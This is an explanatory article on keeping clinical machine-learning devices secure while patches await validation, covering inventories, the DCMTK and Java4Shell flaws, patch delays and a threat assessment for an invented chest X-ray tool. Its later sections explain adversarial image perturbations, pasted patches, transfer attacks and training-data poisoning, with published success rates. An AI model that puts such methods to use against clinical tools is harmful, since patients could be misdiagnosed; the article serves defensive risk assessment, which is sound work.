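# Keeping deployed clinical machine-learning models secure when every update must be validated

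## How clinical models are approved, installed and changed

A clinical model is a machine-learning model that clinicians use to care for individual patients. Some analyse scans, some warn when a ward patient is getting worse, and some draft notes. Many are legally medical devices, so a regulator oversees them. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

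Frequent updates keep ordinary software secure, but they are hard to reconcile with the testing that medical products need. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the vendor writes a patch and customers install it within days or weeks. Medical products undergo validation, which is documented testing that the product meets its specification and works for its intended clinical use. Their makers avoid frequent changes because the results hold only for the version they tested. A hospital that leaves a known flaw in place gives attackers a way in, but if it installs an untested fix, it may be treating patients with a product that nobody has shown to work.

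Hospitals faced this conflict in November 2026, when researchers disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in the open-source version of the Java platform. According to *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026), an attacker could use it to read sensitive data, crash an application or, under certain conditions, run code without logging in. Hospital teams searched their networks and medical devices and raced to "patch before they hack", as an American Hospital Association adviser put it, quoted in *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (Inquisitr, 2026). A day later, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempts to exploit the flaw but no confirmed success, while several vendors were still working on fixes. A hospital can patch its own Java server as soon as a fix exists, but it normally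 has to wait for the manufacturer if the same Java version runs inside a device that reads scans.

US law requires manufacturers to offer patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities, as the FDA explained in a public briefing. This duty applies to submissions made from 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The law also requires manufacturers to validate each patch before they release it. The FDA took that position as early as *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software* (2005), which classed security fixes as design changes. The same guidance answers "usually not" to the question of whether a patch needs its own review beforehand. So a hospital waiting for an ordinary security patch is mostly waiting for the manufacturer to test it, and seldom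 for a regulator. In February 2026 an international standard, ISO 13485, replaced the quality rules behind the 2005 guidance, but the FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar.

### Routes to market

A manufacturer can bring a device to the US market by three routes. In a 510(k), it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no such predecessor. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, counted 1,195 of the 1,247 devices on the FDA's list (96%) as having come through the 510(k) route. In the European Union, the manufacturer needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, and an independent certifying company, called a notified body, must first assess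 all but the lowest-risk products.

The FDA does no premarket testing itself; in a fact sheet on device cybersecurity, it assigns that job to the manufacturer. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, point out that other software generates much of a model automatically from data, so assessors must examine the training data and the training procedure as well as the resulting model. They also found that methods and rigour varied between assessors.

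Some models reach patients outside these routes. Hospitals build models for their own wards, and vendors of electronic patient records include risk scores in their software. Regulators have not reviewed some of these models as devices. They probably haven't reviewed note-drafting tools built on large language models either, since The Medical Futurist found no authorised device that used generative AI as of September 2026. The hospital or the record vendor decides how much testing a change to an unreviewed model gets.

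### An example: a chest X-ray tool

The worked figures from here on use an invented product that reads chest X-rays and raises an alert when it finds signs of a collapsed lung. Real tools of this type exist, such as AZmed's Rayvolve PTX-PE, which has an entry dated March 2025 in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. None of the numbers below describe that product.

The hospital sends the tool 200 images a day, and 4 of them show a collapsed lung. The tool's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of healthy images that it correctly leaves alone, is also 0.90. On an average day that gives:

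- true alerts: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
- missed cases: 4 × 0.10 = 0.4, or two every five days
- false alerts: 196 × 0.10 = 19.6

Radiologists therefore see about 23 alerts a day, of which only about 16% are correct. A share this low is normal for a rare condition, because images without the condition outnumber those with it 49 to 1.

The tool gives each image a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the threshold, and sensitivity rises to 0.95 while specificity falls to 0.80. The tool now catches 3.8 cases and raises 39.2 false alerts a day. Over five days, the hospital gains one extra detection and gets 98 extra false alerts. A single number in a configuration file sets this trade-off, but whether it is worthwhile is a clinical question.

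Someone also has to handle the extra alerts. In a study recounted by Petersen and colleagues, researchers found that Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, considerably changed nurses' daily work. The nurses had to do a good deal of repair work to fit the system into the hospital's routines, and a later change to the alerts could disrupt those routines again.

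### The layers, and who may change them

The X-ray tool combines parts from different suppliers. It receives images, usually in the DICOM format, from the PACS, the hospital system that stores and distributes medical images. It sends its findings back to the PACS or to the patient record.

| Layer | In the X-ray tool | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The numbers, fixed in training, that turn an image into a score | The manufacturer |
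| Threshold | The score at which the tool raises an alert | The manufacturer; on some products the hospital, within a validated range |
| Input processing | Code that crops, resizes and adjusts the brightness of each image | The manufacturer |
| Software libraries | Ready-made components, such as one that opens DICOM files | The manufacturer |
| Operating system | Windows or Linux on the server | The manufacturer if it supplies the machine; otherwise the hospital, within the manufacturer's instructions |
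| Connections | Links to the PACS and the patient record | The hospital, together with the vendors of those systems |

The FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for the security of libraries written by others, as well as for the device's performance, because the manufacturer chose to use them. A flaw in one library can affect many products at once. In July 2026, Philips (2026) told customers about a US government advisory on DCMTK, a DICOM toolkit widely used in imaging software. An attacker could exploit the flaw to expose patient information or crash imaging services. Philips knew of no affected products of its own, but a hospital cannot easily determine whether a product is affected without the manufacturer's help.

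Responsibility for the operating system is unclear. Philips repeatedly states in its notices that customers may change a product's software or configuration only through procedures that Philips has validated, authorised and communicated for that product. The rule expressly includes operating-system security patches. In a notice on 25 June 2026, Philips applied it to a critical Windows kernel flaw that could let an attacker run code remotely without logging in. Microsoft had released a patch, and Philips reported Microsoft's advice to install it immediately, then repeated its own rule.

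Several of the products that Philips listed as possibly affected, including software for electrocardiograms, are software-only. According to a footnote, the customer owns the operating system for these products and is responsible for applying mitigations, but Philips was still evaluating what those mitigations should be. A hospital could therefore be responsible for protecting a Windows machine it owned, and have Microsoft's patch available, but have no authorised procedure for installing it. The rule also covers Philips's clinical machine-learning models, such as the Cardiologs Holter Platform on the FDA list, though it isn't specific to machine learning.

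This is one company's policy, but a legal rule supports it. The FDA's May 2024 guidance defines remanufacturing as any act that significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use, even if the change improves the device. An organisation that remanufactures a device takes on a manufacturer's obligations. The FDA indicated in its 2021 draft that many software updates and patches would likely count as remanufacturing if the original manufacturer had not authorised them, according to ACR's *FDA Releases Documents on Device Remanufacturing and Third Party Servicing*. The final version treats them much the same way, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, with a short list of exceptions such as running diagnostics and managing user accounts.

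Hospitals are allowed to patch devices. In its fact sheet, the FDA treats the belief that they cannot as a myth, and accepts that they may need to change devices or the infrastructure around them. It recommends that they assess the risk and work closely with the manufacturer. In practice, hospitals have the most freedom to change the network and connections, and almost none to change the model.

Delaying patches has become harder to justify as attacks speed up. A security chief at the US hospital group Corewell Health argued in *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review) that advanced AI models shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. Jefferson Health, in Philadelphia, was setting expectations for same-day patching. Another executive pointed out that clinical systems have longer upgrade cycles because they have to stay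 running.

### Security patches, model updates and drift

A security patch, such as replacing a vulnerable Java version, removes a software vulnerability and is not intended to change clinical output. A model update, such as retraining the X-ray tool on new images, changes the parameters, threshold or input processing in a way that can alter clinical output. An update may also need a new submission to the regulator, depending on how much it could affect safety or effectiveness and whether the regulator has authorised that kind of change in advance.

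A change intended only to improve security can still alter a model's clinical output. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the library that opens DICOM files to close a security hole, and the new version rounds pixel values slightly differently. Most scores will barely move, but an image that scored just above the alert threshold may now score just below it, and the alert disappears. The only way to detect such changes is to run the new version on test images and compare its output with the old version's. This is the best reason to validate security patches, and it applies much more strongly to a library that handles images than to one that manages passwords.

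Most of this concerns locked models, whose parameters stay fixed after release, so the same input gives the same output until the manufacturer issues a new version. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data while in use, so it gradually diverges from the version the manufacturer validated.

A model's performance can change even when its parameters are locked, because sensitivity and specificity also depend on the patients and the equipment. Petersen and colleagues give two examples of how strong this dependence can be. A system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays performed poorly when researchers moved it from one recording site to others. A system for diagnosing hip fractures relied mainly on patient traits and hospital process variables, almost regardless of the X-ray itself. A new scanner or admissions routine could degrade a model like that even if its software stayed the same.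 Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that makes past performance a poor guide to present performance. It is therefore a reason to change a model even when no attacker is involved.

### Why models are harder to patch than other software

Two papers from 2020, both largely from Microsoft, describe the problem from a software security perspective. Neither is specifically about medical devices, so they are best read as an early account of difficulties that clinical products share.

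Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, five of them in healthcare. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 out of 28, which does not match its table.) The sample was weighted heavily towards security-sensitive organisations, so the proportion lacking the right tools may well have been higher among organisations generally at the time.

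The interviewers compared this with "Patch Tuesday", the regular day on which Microsoft and other companies release fixes that customers install according to their own policies. An ordinary vulnerability gets a public identification number and a severity score, and a security team can check whether it is affected. Siva Kumar and colleagues found no equivalent for flaws in models, and no guidelines for patching them. When attackers corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, through data poisoning (feeding a model bad data so that it learns what the attacker wants), Microsoft suspended it. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that suspension may not be possible for every system. A hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent scans would need another way to sort them before it could suspend the model.

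They also doubted that anyone could validate a repaired model properly. The tester has to show that it performs as well as the old one and that the weakness is gone. The second is difficult because an adversarial example (an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output) built against one model often works against another, so a retrained model can have the same weakness.

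Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found that much of the trouble was in the code around the model. That code is often written for a particular distribution of model outputs. In the X-ray tool, a retrained model might rank images more accurately but give them all lower scores. If the threshold stayed the same, the new model would miss more collapsed lungs than the less accurate one it replaced. In systems that process stored outputs, engineers also had to run the old version alongside the new one until the new one had produced enough data. They therefore could not issue quick fixes, and vulnerabilities in models often persisted for a long time.

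They suggested leaving the model unchanged and protecting it with separate guards, which engineers can update faster when a new attack appears. This suits a locked clinical model because the parameters that the manufacturer validated don't change. But Evtimov and colleagues found that the methods for keeping invalid inputs out were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected. A guard also rejects some genuine images by mistake. If it rejected 1% of them, the X-ray tool would leave two patients' X-rays unread each day. A guard inside the product therefore needs validation too.

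## Listing what is installed and what holds up a patch

When a new flaw becomes public, a hospital must find out which of its products contain the faulty software before it can ask anyone for a fix. This can be slow for a clinical model, because it often arrives inside a larger product with components from suppliers the hospital has never dealt with. According to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025), patients often hold hospitals responsible for the security of their devices, but hospitals typically lack information about the devices' vulnerabilities, and manufacturers have little involvement after the sale.

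### Building the inventory

The most successful hospitals keep a single device inventory, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for the staff who maintain medical equipment. With separate lists, the equipment team might record the X-ray machine and the IT department the server, while nobody records the model running on that server. A record for the invented X-ray tool could look like this:

| Entry | X-ray tool | Reason for recording it |
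|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Version 3.2, threshold 0.62 | Test results and security notices apply to particular versions |
| Host | Hospital server, Intel Xeon (Ice Lake) | Some flaws need a particular processor |
| Operating system | Windows Server 2019, owned by the hospital | Settles who has to patch it |
| Bundled runtimes | Java 17.0.9 | The product's own copy of Java does not update along with the hospital's |
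| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | Manufacturer's file for version 3.2, which includes DCMTK 3.6.8 | Staff can search all products for one component |
| Security disclosure form (MDS2) | Form for version 3.2 | Gives the manufacturer's answers on security features and on who may install patches |
| End of support | December 2028 | The manufacturer will issue no patches after this date |
| Connections | PACS, patient record, manufacturer's remote maintenance link | Attackers can use them, and staff must retest them after a change |
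| Owner | A named radiologist and a named IT engineer | Somebody has to act on a notice |

Purchase records are a reasonable place to start, but they can miss models that came as a feature of another product. For imaging models, the PACS settings are more useful because they list the systems to which the PACS sends images. For risk scores inside the patient record, staff have to ask the record system's administrators which scores are switched on. The next step is to ask each manufacturer for an SBOM, which lists the product's software components and their versions, and an MDS2 (Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security), a standard questionnaire about the device's security features. Both have to match the installed version, so the hospital needs new copies after every update.

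A match in an SBOM needs further checking. Some suppliers add a security fix to an old version of a component without changing its version number, as the security firm Hacktron notes in *Java4Shell*. A search by version number would then flag a product that is already patched. A search can also miss a vulnerable product if the manufacturer left a component out of the SBOM.

Scanning the network can fill some of the gaps. When one DICOM program connects to another, the reply normally identifies the software that sent it and often the version. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) used these replies to survey DICOM services that were open to the internet. The researchers opened a connection, sent a harmless test message and never requested patient data. After removing decoys and other false results, they had 3,979 services, but they could not match 1,069 (27%) to any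 known product. A hospital that ran the same test on its own network would probably also get a partial list, and it would still need the SBOMs.

The inventory should also cover the products used with the model. Radiology Business' *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers* describes a recall of certain versions of GE's Centricity Universal Viewer, which could expose login details on the local workstation. According to the FDA's notice, an unauthorised person might then disrupt the system or manipulate data. If radiologists read the X-ray tool's alerts in such a viewer, an attacker might interfere with the alerts without tampering with the model.

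### Why patches take so long

A patch is first delayed while the manufacturer validates it. *Caring about IoT Security*, an interview study of eight hospital security experts with an average of 20 years of industry experience, cites certification rules as a reason devices are hard to patch. In the United States, those rules delay patches mainly through this validation testing.

There are good reasons to test updates before installing them. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) recounts how a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, including at hospitals, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion in the US alone.

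After the manufacturer releases a patch, the hospital has to test and install it on each type of device, and sometimes on each device separately. According to *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)*, most hospital administrators don't let devices fetch patches directly from the internet, and many older devices cannot check that a patch is genuine. For *Patching Up*, Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people at nine care organisations and three manufacturers and collected data on how 25 devices were updated. They found the work laborious and costly for both care organisations and manufacturers. They doubt that conventional patching can work in healthcare without overwhelming it, a more pessimistic conclusion than most official guidance suggests.

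*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on delays inside hospitals. It draws on more than four years of meeting records from an Australian state health agency and the company that patched its 1,500 servers. Of the 232 completed tasks examined, 132 (57%) had run late. This is not the share of all patches that were late, because the teams used the records to track matters that needed discussion, which probably over-represents difficult jobs. These were ordinary servers, so the study shows how much delay is possible even without the extra rules for medical devices.

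Fifty-four percent of the delays occurred while the teams were installing patches. Most patches needed a restart, and the hospitals had to agree to the downtime. The usual slot was four hours, but some patches needed several restarts and did not fit. Hospitals asked for postponements, and the agency banned changes during periods such as the end of the year. One job, patching servers at rural sites by USB, took seven months instead of two weeks.

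At the average rate, a four-hour outage of the X-ray tool would affect about 33 images and delay 0.6 true alerts. Radiologists would still read the images, and the tool could process the backlog afterwards. The effect is modest, and a hospital could reduce it further by choosing a quiet night. Downtime is a bigger obstacle for a model that staff rely on to decide which patient to see first.

Old software connected to the system being patched also delays patches. Dissanayake and colleagues repeatedly found patches that teams could not install because something else depended on an older version. In one case, the teams planned a week to replace outdated versions of Internet Explorer on Windows 2008 servers, but the task took 11 months. The X-ray tool could have the same problem if its new version needed a newer Windows and the software linking it to the patient record only ran on the old one.

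Once support has ended, there is usually no fix to install. A legacy system is equipment or software that hospitals still use but can no longer reasonably protect against current threats. The Australian teams could upgrade such systems, retire them or pay the vendor for extended support. All three options were expensive, and most of the systems ran critical medical services.

Hospitals sometimes leave software unpatched even when its vendor still supports it. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread through hospitals in England by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Most of the infected machines there ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported.

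Patches are often late because nobody is clearly responsible for the work. Most late tasks in the Australian study had several causes, with 417 counted in all. Poor coordination was the most common, at 24.9%, followed by people supplying information late, at 16.8%. Staff missed emails or did not know whom to contact when something went wrong. The teams also had no shared online record of their servers, so they had to wait for one another to supply basic details. A good inventory would have removed at least this delay.

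Drawing on four years of running hospital infrastructure, Allani writes in *Medical Device Defence* that staff file an exception for a device they can't patch, leave it on the network without added protection, and never return to it. He also writes that manufacturers usually don't respond when hospitals ask about known flaws. This is one person's experience, though he considers it the norm. Keeping track of exceptions takes little effort. Training material from the University of Minnesota recommends a log of approvals and exceptions and suggests tracking the percentage of devices patched within 90 days. Each exception in the log should also have an owner and an expiry date.

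### How far behind hospitals are

In September 2022, the FBI reported in *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022) that 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities as of that January. The FBI took this figure from industry research, according to National Law Review's *FBI Issues Notice to Health Industry Highlighting Risks* (2022). The figure is now more than four years old. It also combines medical devices with other equipment, so the share among medical devices alone could be quite different.

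A newer survey by RunSafe Security (2026), which sells security tools for devices, covered 551 healthcare professionals in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. It was run on the online platform Pollfish in March 2026. According to TechTarget, all the respondents took part in decisions about buying medical devices. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* reports that 28% of organisations ran devices past the end of support, and 44% admitted running such devices with known, unpatched flaws. The two figures cannot both be shares of all respondents, because the second is larger than the first. If the 44% refers only to the organisations with unsupported devices, it amounts to about 12% of the total.

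The 28% is a share of organisations, so a hospital with one unsupported device counts as much as one with hundreds. The figure may be too low, because buyers may not know which devices on the wards are still supported. RunSafe has a commercial interest in the subject, but 28% is hardly alarming for a sector with so much old equipment.

Estimates of how long patching takes are weaker. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, writes on its *UPGRADE* page that healthcare technology "can take over a year to patch at scale", compared with days or weeks for consumer products, but does not explain how it arrived at this. An average of 491 days for critical updates also circulates, but it appears neither on the *UPGRADE* page nor in the agency's launch announcement, so it needs a better source before anyone relies on it. In the UK, NHS Digital's guidance puts the time to patch a medical device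 at up to three months after a patch becomes available, according to *To Patch or Not to Patch*. That is a planning assumption, and actual delays may be longer.

Yaben and colleagues observed the software directly, so their numbers are firmer, although they cover only systems exposed to the internet. Of the 3,979 services, 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. The most common software was DCMTK, the DICOM toolkit, found in 1,477 services. About 700 of those ran versions with a serious flaw that had been public since 2022. When the researchers repeated the scan in April and May, 87 services had newer software, but they saw no such updates among the services with the 2022 flaw. Operators had left that flaw unpatched for four years, and news of a newer one apparently didn't prompt them to update either.

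ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme aims to cut patching time from months to days. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* announces up to $43 million for ten teams, which must meet milestones to receive the money. Siemens Healthineers leads a team developing a system to help hospitals, especially those with few resources, identify, prioritise, plan and install security upgrades across their equipment. Other teams are building digital twins, software copies of devices on which staff can test a patch before installing it on the real ones.

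Digital twins could reduce both the repeated testing and the downtime. The programme's published aims concern vulnerabilities and hospital operations, but a clinical model also needs its outputs checked. A twin of the X-ray tool would have to show that the patched version starts, connects to the PACS, and gives the same scores as the old version on the same images. The programme also can't do much about manufacturers that don't respond.

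### DCMTK: one toolkit in many products

Abhinav Agarwal, a security researcher, reported five flaws to DCMTK's maintainers on 11 May 2026. The maintainers wrote the first fix within a day and had added the rest to the public source code by 29 May, according to the timeline in *OFFIS DCMTK* (Agarwal, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its advisory on 30 June, and Philips passed it on to its customers in July. For the 32 days before the advisory, attackers could have worked out the flaws from the fixes, while most hospitals had no reason to look for them.

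On 30 June there was still no numbered release with the fixes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50003* (2026), the official record of the most serious flaw, directs users to a snapshot of the current code until a release is ready. The flaws affected every version up to and including 3.7.0. In repeated scans, Yaben and colleagues saw that some operators had installed version 3.7 only that spring, to remove a different serious flaw. Those operators now needed another update.

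A device manufacturer has to validate one fixed version, so a snapshot that changes whenever the developers add code is awkward to use. The manufacturer can instead copy the individual fixes into the version of DCMTK it has already validated. This changes much less code, which reduces retesting and the risk of altering how the product reads pixel values.

The severity scores do not measure the danger to a particular product. The highest-scoring of the five flaws, at 9.8 out of 10, lets a malicious image server write files outside the intended folder, but only when a DCMTK program fetches images from that server in a particular storage mode. If the X-ray tool only receives images sent by the PACS and never fetches them, this flaw does not affect it.

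Two of the flaws with a lower score, 7.5, could be more serious for the tool. An attacker who can reach it over the network can keep sending malformed connection requests without logging in. Each request uses memory that the image-receiving program never releases, so the program eventually stops. The hospital would then lose the tool's 3.6 true alerts a day until somebody noticed. The remaining two flaws are in a separate program that gives scanners lists of scheduled patients.

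A hospital can learn from the SBOM that a product contains DCMTK, but it needs the manufacturer to explain how the product uses DCMTK. Until then, the hospital can follow Agarwal's advice to keep DICOM services on trusted networks.

Agarwal found the five flaws using ordinary Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Security Researcher Identifies Quintet of Bugs in Toolkit*. If those subscriptions are enough to find flaws in such a widely used toolkit, manufacturers should expect many more reports about the components in their products.

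### Java4Shell: newer machines at risk

Calif, the security firm that disclosed Java4Shell on 17 November 2026, also used AI. It says one of its researchers found the flaw in an hour and developed a working exploit in two more, for less than $200 in total AI usage. The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026) repeats this claim and names the tool as OpenAI's Codex, while Financial Express' *Why a new security flaw in Java has triggered urgent advisories worldwide* names OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model. Both may be right, since Codex is a coding tool that runs OpenAI's models. The cost excludes the researcher's expertise, but three hours is still very short compared with the months a device patch can take.

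The flaw is in a faster version of Java's Base64 decoder that runs on certain processors. Base64 is a common way of writing binary data as plain text. If the input is 64 letter As followed by an equals sign, the faster version miscalculates a length and writes 64 bytes into a space that may hold only 50. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which an attacker can exploit to crash the program or, in some applications, take control of it. Many applications decode Base64 while checking a password, so the attacker may not need an account.

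According to Hacktron, a system is vulnerable only if all of these are true:

- It runs an unpatched version of Java 17 from 17.0.6 onwards, or an affected later version.
- It has a recent Intel or AMD processor with a particular set of instructions. On the Intel side these start with the Ice Lake generation, and on the AMD side with Zen 4.
- An application on it decodes Base64 text that an attacker can supply.

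Digitec's *Java4Shell* (2026) confirms that standard versions of Java 8 and 11 don't have the Java4Shell flaw. A ten-year-old imaging workstation with Java 8 was therefore safe from it, while a new server might not have been. The workstation probably has other flaws, but a hospital that searched its oldest equipment first for Java4Shell would have started in the wrong place. Users of Java 18 to 20, 22 to 24 and 26 were in the worst position, because those versions are vulnerable but no longer receive updates, so they had to move to another version.

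As hospitals searched their devices for vulnerable copies of Java, CISA warned that copies bundled with other products may not be listed separately in an inventory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. A hospital that had recorded only "chest X-ray tool, version 3.2" would have had to check the server for a bundled copy or wait for the manufacturer's answer.

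With the fuller record in the table, staff could see that the X-ray tool runs Java 17.0.9 on an Ice Lake processor and so meets the first two conditions. They would still have to ask the manufacturer about the third. If the tool has a web login page for staff, for example, it may well decode Base64 from anyone who can reach that page.

Hacktron advises customers to follow the vendor's update procedure rather than replace the Java version inside such a product themselves. As a temporary alternative, a Java startup setting can turn off the faster decoding code and leave the rest of Java unchanged. Decoding still works, but more slowly. For the X-ray tool, this would be a much smaller change to validate than a new version of Java, and the manufacturer could approve it while testing the full update. Under a rule like Philips's, the hospital would still need the manufacturer's approval.

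## Judging how the model could be attacked

Once staff have an inventory, they can look up known software flaws. But attackers can also reach a clinical model through the images it reads or the data it learns from, and no SBOM lists weaknesses of that kind. A threat assessment should cover both. For each possible attack, its writers set down who would gain, what access they would need, what the model would do wrong, and who would notice. An assessment of the invented X-ray tool could start like this:

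| Attack | Who might gain | Access needed | What the tool would do | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered image | A clinic that earns money from follow-up scans | The image, before the tool reads it | Raise a false alert or miss a collapsed lung | A radiologist who reads the image independently |
| Forged image | A blackmailer, or someone who wants to harm one patient | The PACS or the network | Report correctly on a false image | Possibly nobody, until symptoms or a later scan contradict it |
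| Poisoned training data | A saboteur | The manufacturer's training images or labels | Miss cases that carry a certain mark | The manufacturer, if it tests for that mark |
| Altered model file | An intruder or a dishonest insider | The server, or the manufacturer's update system | Whatever the attacker wants | IT staff who compare the file with the original |
| Flaw in a software library | A ransomware gang | The network the tool is on | Stop, or run the attacker's code | Anyone who sees that the alerts have stopped |

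An attack is more plausible when someone has a motive for it. Hardly anyone profits when an X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung, so an attack to cause that error is unlikely. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) looks mainly at US health insurance, where doctors and hospitals want higher payments and insurers want lower ones. In one scenario, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might at first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer started checking whose mole it was, the dermatologist could alter the right patient's photograph so that the model classified it as melanoma.

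The attacker in this scenario took the photograph and is authorized to handle it, so passwords and firewalls would not help. An X-ray clinic could have a similar motive. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, had already pointed out that a positive chest X-ray often justifies better-paid procedures, such as a CT scan or a biopsy.

Outsiders can often get into hospital systems more easily than into those of other organisations. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven compared hospitals with banks in an interview with Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*. Hospitals relax some controls because any delay may affect care, and ward workstations stay logged in for an entire shift. An assessment that assumes every user has to enter a password may therefore be too optimistic.

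Whether anyone notices an attack depends largely on how often the attacker strikes. If someone fooled the X-ray tool on every image, it would miss all 4 collapsed lungs and raise 196 false alerts a day, and radiologists would probably complain within hours. If the attacker suppressed one true alert a week, the tool's missed cases would rise from 2.8 to 3.8 a week, which is easy to mistake for chance. The success rates in published experiments measure an attack's effect across a whole test set, but a careful attacker would use it sparingly.

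### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example has a precise definition. Let x be an image, y the correct answer and f(x) the model's output. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker wants the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the model as wrong as possible. For images, size usually means the largest change to any single pixel. If the limit is small enough, a person sees no difference between the original image x and the altered image x + δ.

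A simplified version of the X-ray tool shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose the tool computes its score by multiplying each of an image's 1,000,000 pixels by a weight and adding the results. Every weight is 0.00001 in size, but some are positive and some are negative. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can choose the direction of each change so that it lowers the score. Together, the changes lower the score by 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02 = 0.2. An image that scored 0.75 now scores 0.55, which is below the threshold of 0.62, so the tool no longer raises an alert.

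Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.0002. This is why ordinary scanner noise doesn't have the same effect, and why a model can perform very well in normal testing and still be easy to fool. Real neural networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like this when the changes are small.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on three medical tasks in 2018. They trained one model to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and one to find melanoma in skin photographs. All three learned from public images. The researchers then tried changes too small to see, with a limit of 0.02 per pixel, and visible patches that they pasted onto the images. They built each attack in two ways, on the model itself and on a substitute model that they had trained separately. The models'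 accuracy was as follows:

| Test images | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, built on the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, built on a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, built on the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, built on a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

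An accuracy of 0%, much worse than guessing, means the attack pushed every image to the wrong side of the threshold. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, so displaying it would not have warned anyone.

The ordinary patches were a control, and covering part of the image with one did far less damage than using a specially designed pattern. The 92.1% for chest X-rays is misleading, though, because the model's AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. An AUROC of 1 means that a model ranks every diseased image above every healthy one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Accuracy can hide such a failure when a disease is rare. In the example hospital, a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of the images. An assessment should therefore report an attack's effects on sensitivity and specificity separately.

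Patches need less access than invisible changes, because the same patch works on many images and the attacker never has to alter the files. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who sticks one to the camera lens so that the model finds disease in every patient. No check on the file would reveal the patch, because it is in the original picture, but a person looking at the picture might well see it.

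These were research models, so the figures don't show how robust any product on sale is. Later work suggests that the problem is at least as serious in medicine as elsewhere. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on eye-disease models, reports that Ma and colleagues found medical images easier to attack than ordinary photographs. They attribute this to the complex textures in medical images and to the use of neural networks designed for much larger and more varied collections of photographs.

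Models that read numbers instead of images have the same weakness, but an attacker has to avoid values that look absurd. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) adds 247 medical rules to the definition above, such as one that a patient with diabetes should have raised blood glucose. The target was a model that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether someone will die within four years. Between 33% and 65% of attacks succeeded, depending on the method. These figures are best treated as a first estimate, because Liu assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model and the work came from a student research programme. They still suggest that simple plausibility checks would not be enough to protect a risk score in a patient record.

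### Attacks that transfer from a substitute

An attacker needs a copy of a model to build an attack directly on it, and manufacturers normally keep their models secret. But the attacker can train a substitute model for the same task, alter images so that they fool it, and then use those images on the real product. This often works, probably because models trained for the same task learn to rely on some of the same details.

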